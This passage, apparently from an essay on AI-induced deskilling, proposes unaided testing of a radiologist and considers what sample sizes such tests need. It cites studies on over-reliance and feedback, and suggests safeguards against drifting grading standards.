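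The hospital could also test her regularly without the system, using images whose correct answers come from biopsies and follow-up. It should hold the first test before it introduces the system. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a fall only because the Polish centres had records from before they used AI.

Such tests need to be large. If the share of cancers the radiologist found fell from 80% to 74%, the hospital would need about 770 cancers in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Ten radiologists could read about 77 each, but the hospital could then tell only that the department as a whole had become worse, without knowing which radiologists had.

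The tests should probably be compulsory. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. If radiologists could choose whether to take an unaided test, those who relied most on the system might be the most likely to refuse.

Showing people how much they rely on AI may also help. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 people who were practising fractions. Some received feedback between problems about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for complete answers, and it improved their scores on a later test without AI. Giving more points for solving problems with less help had no detectable effect.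 However, a short experiment with learners doesn't show that feedback would preserve an expert's skill over several years, so the hospital would still need to test its radiologists.

To guard against shifting standards, the radiologist could write down her criteria before she sees any outputs, then date and explain each change. The hospital could mix some early outputs in with later ones to see whether she still grades them the same way. It could also ask for a second opinion from a radiologist who has never used the system, although they will become harder to find as more hospitals adopt AI.
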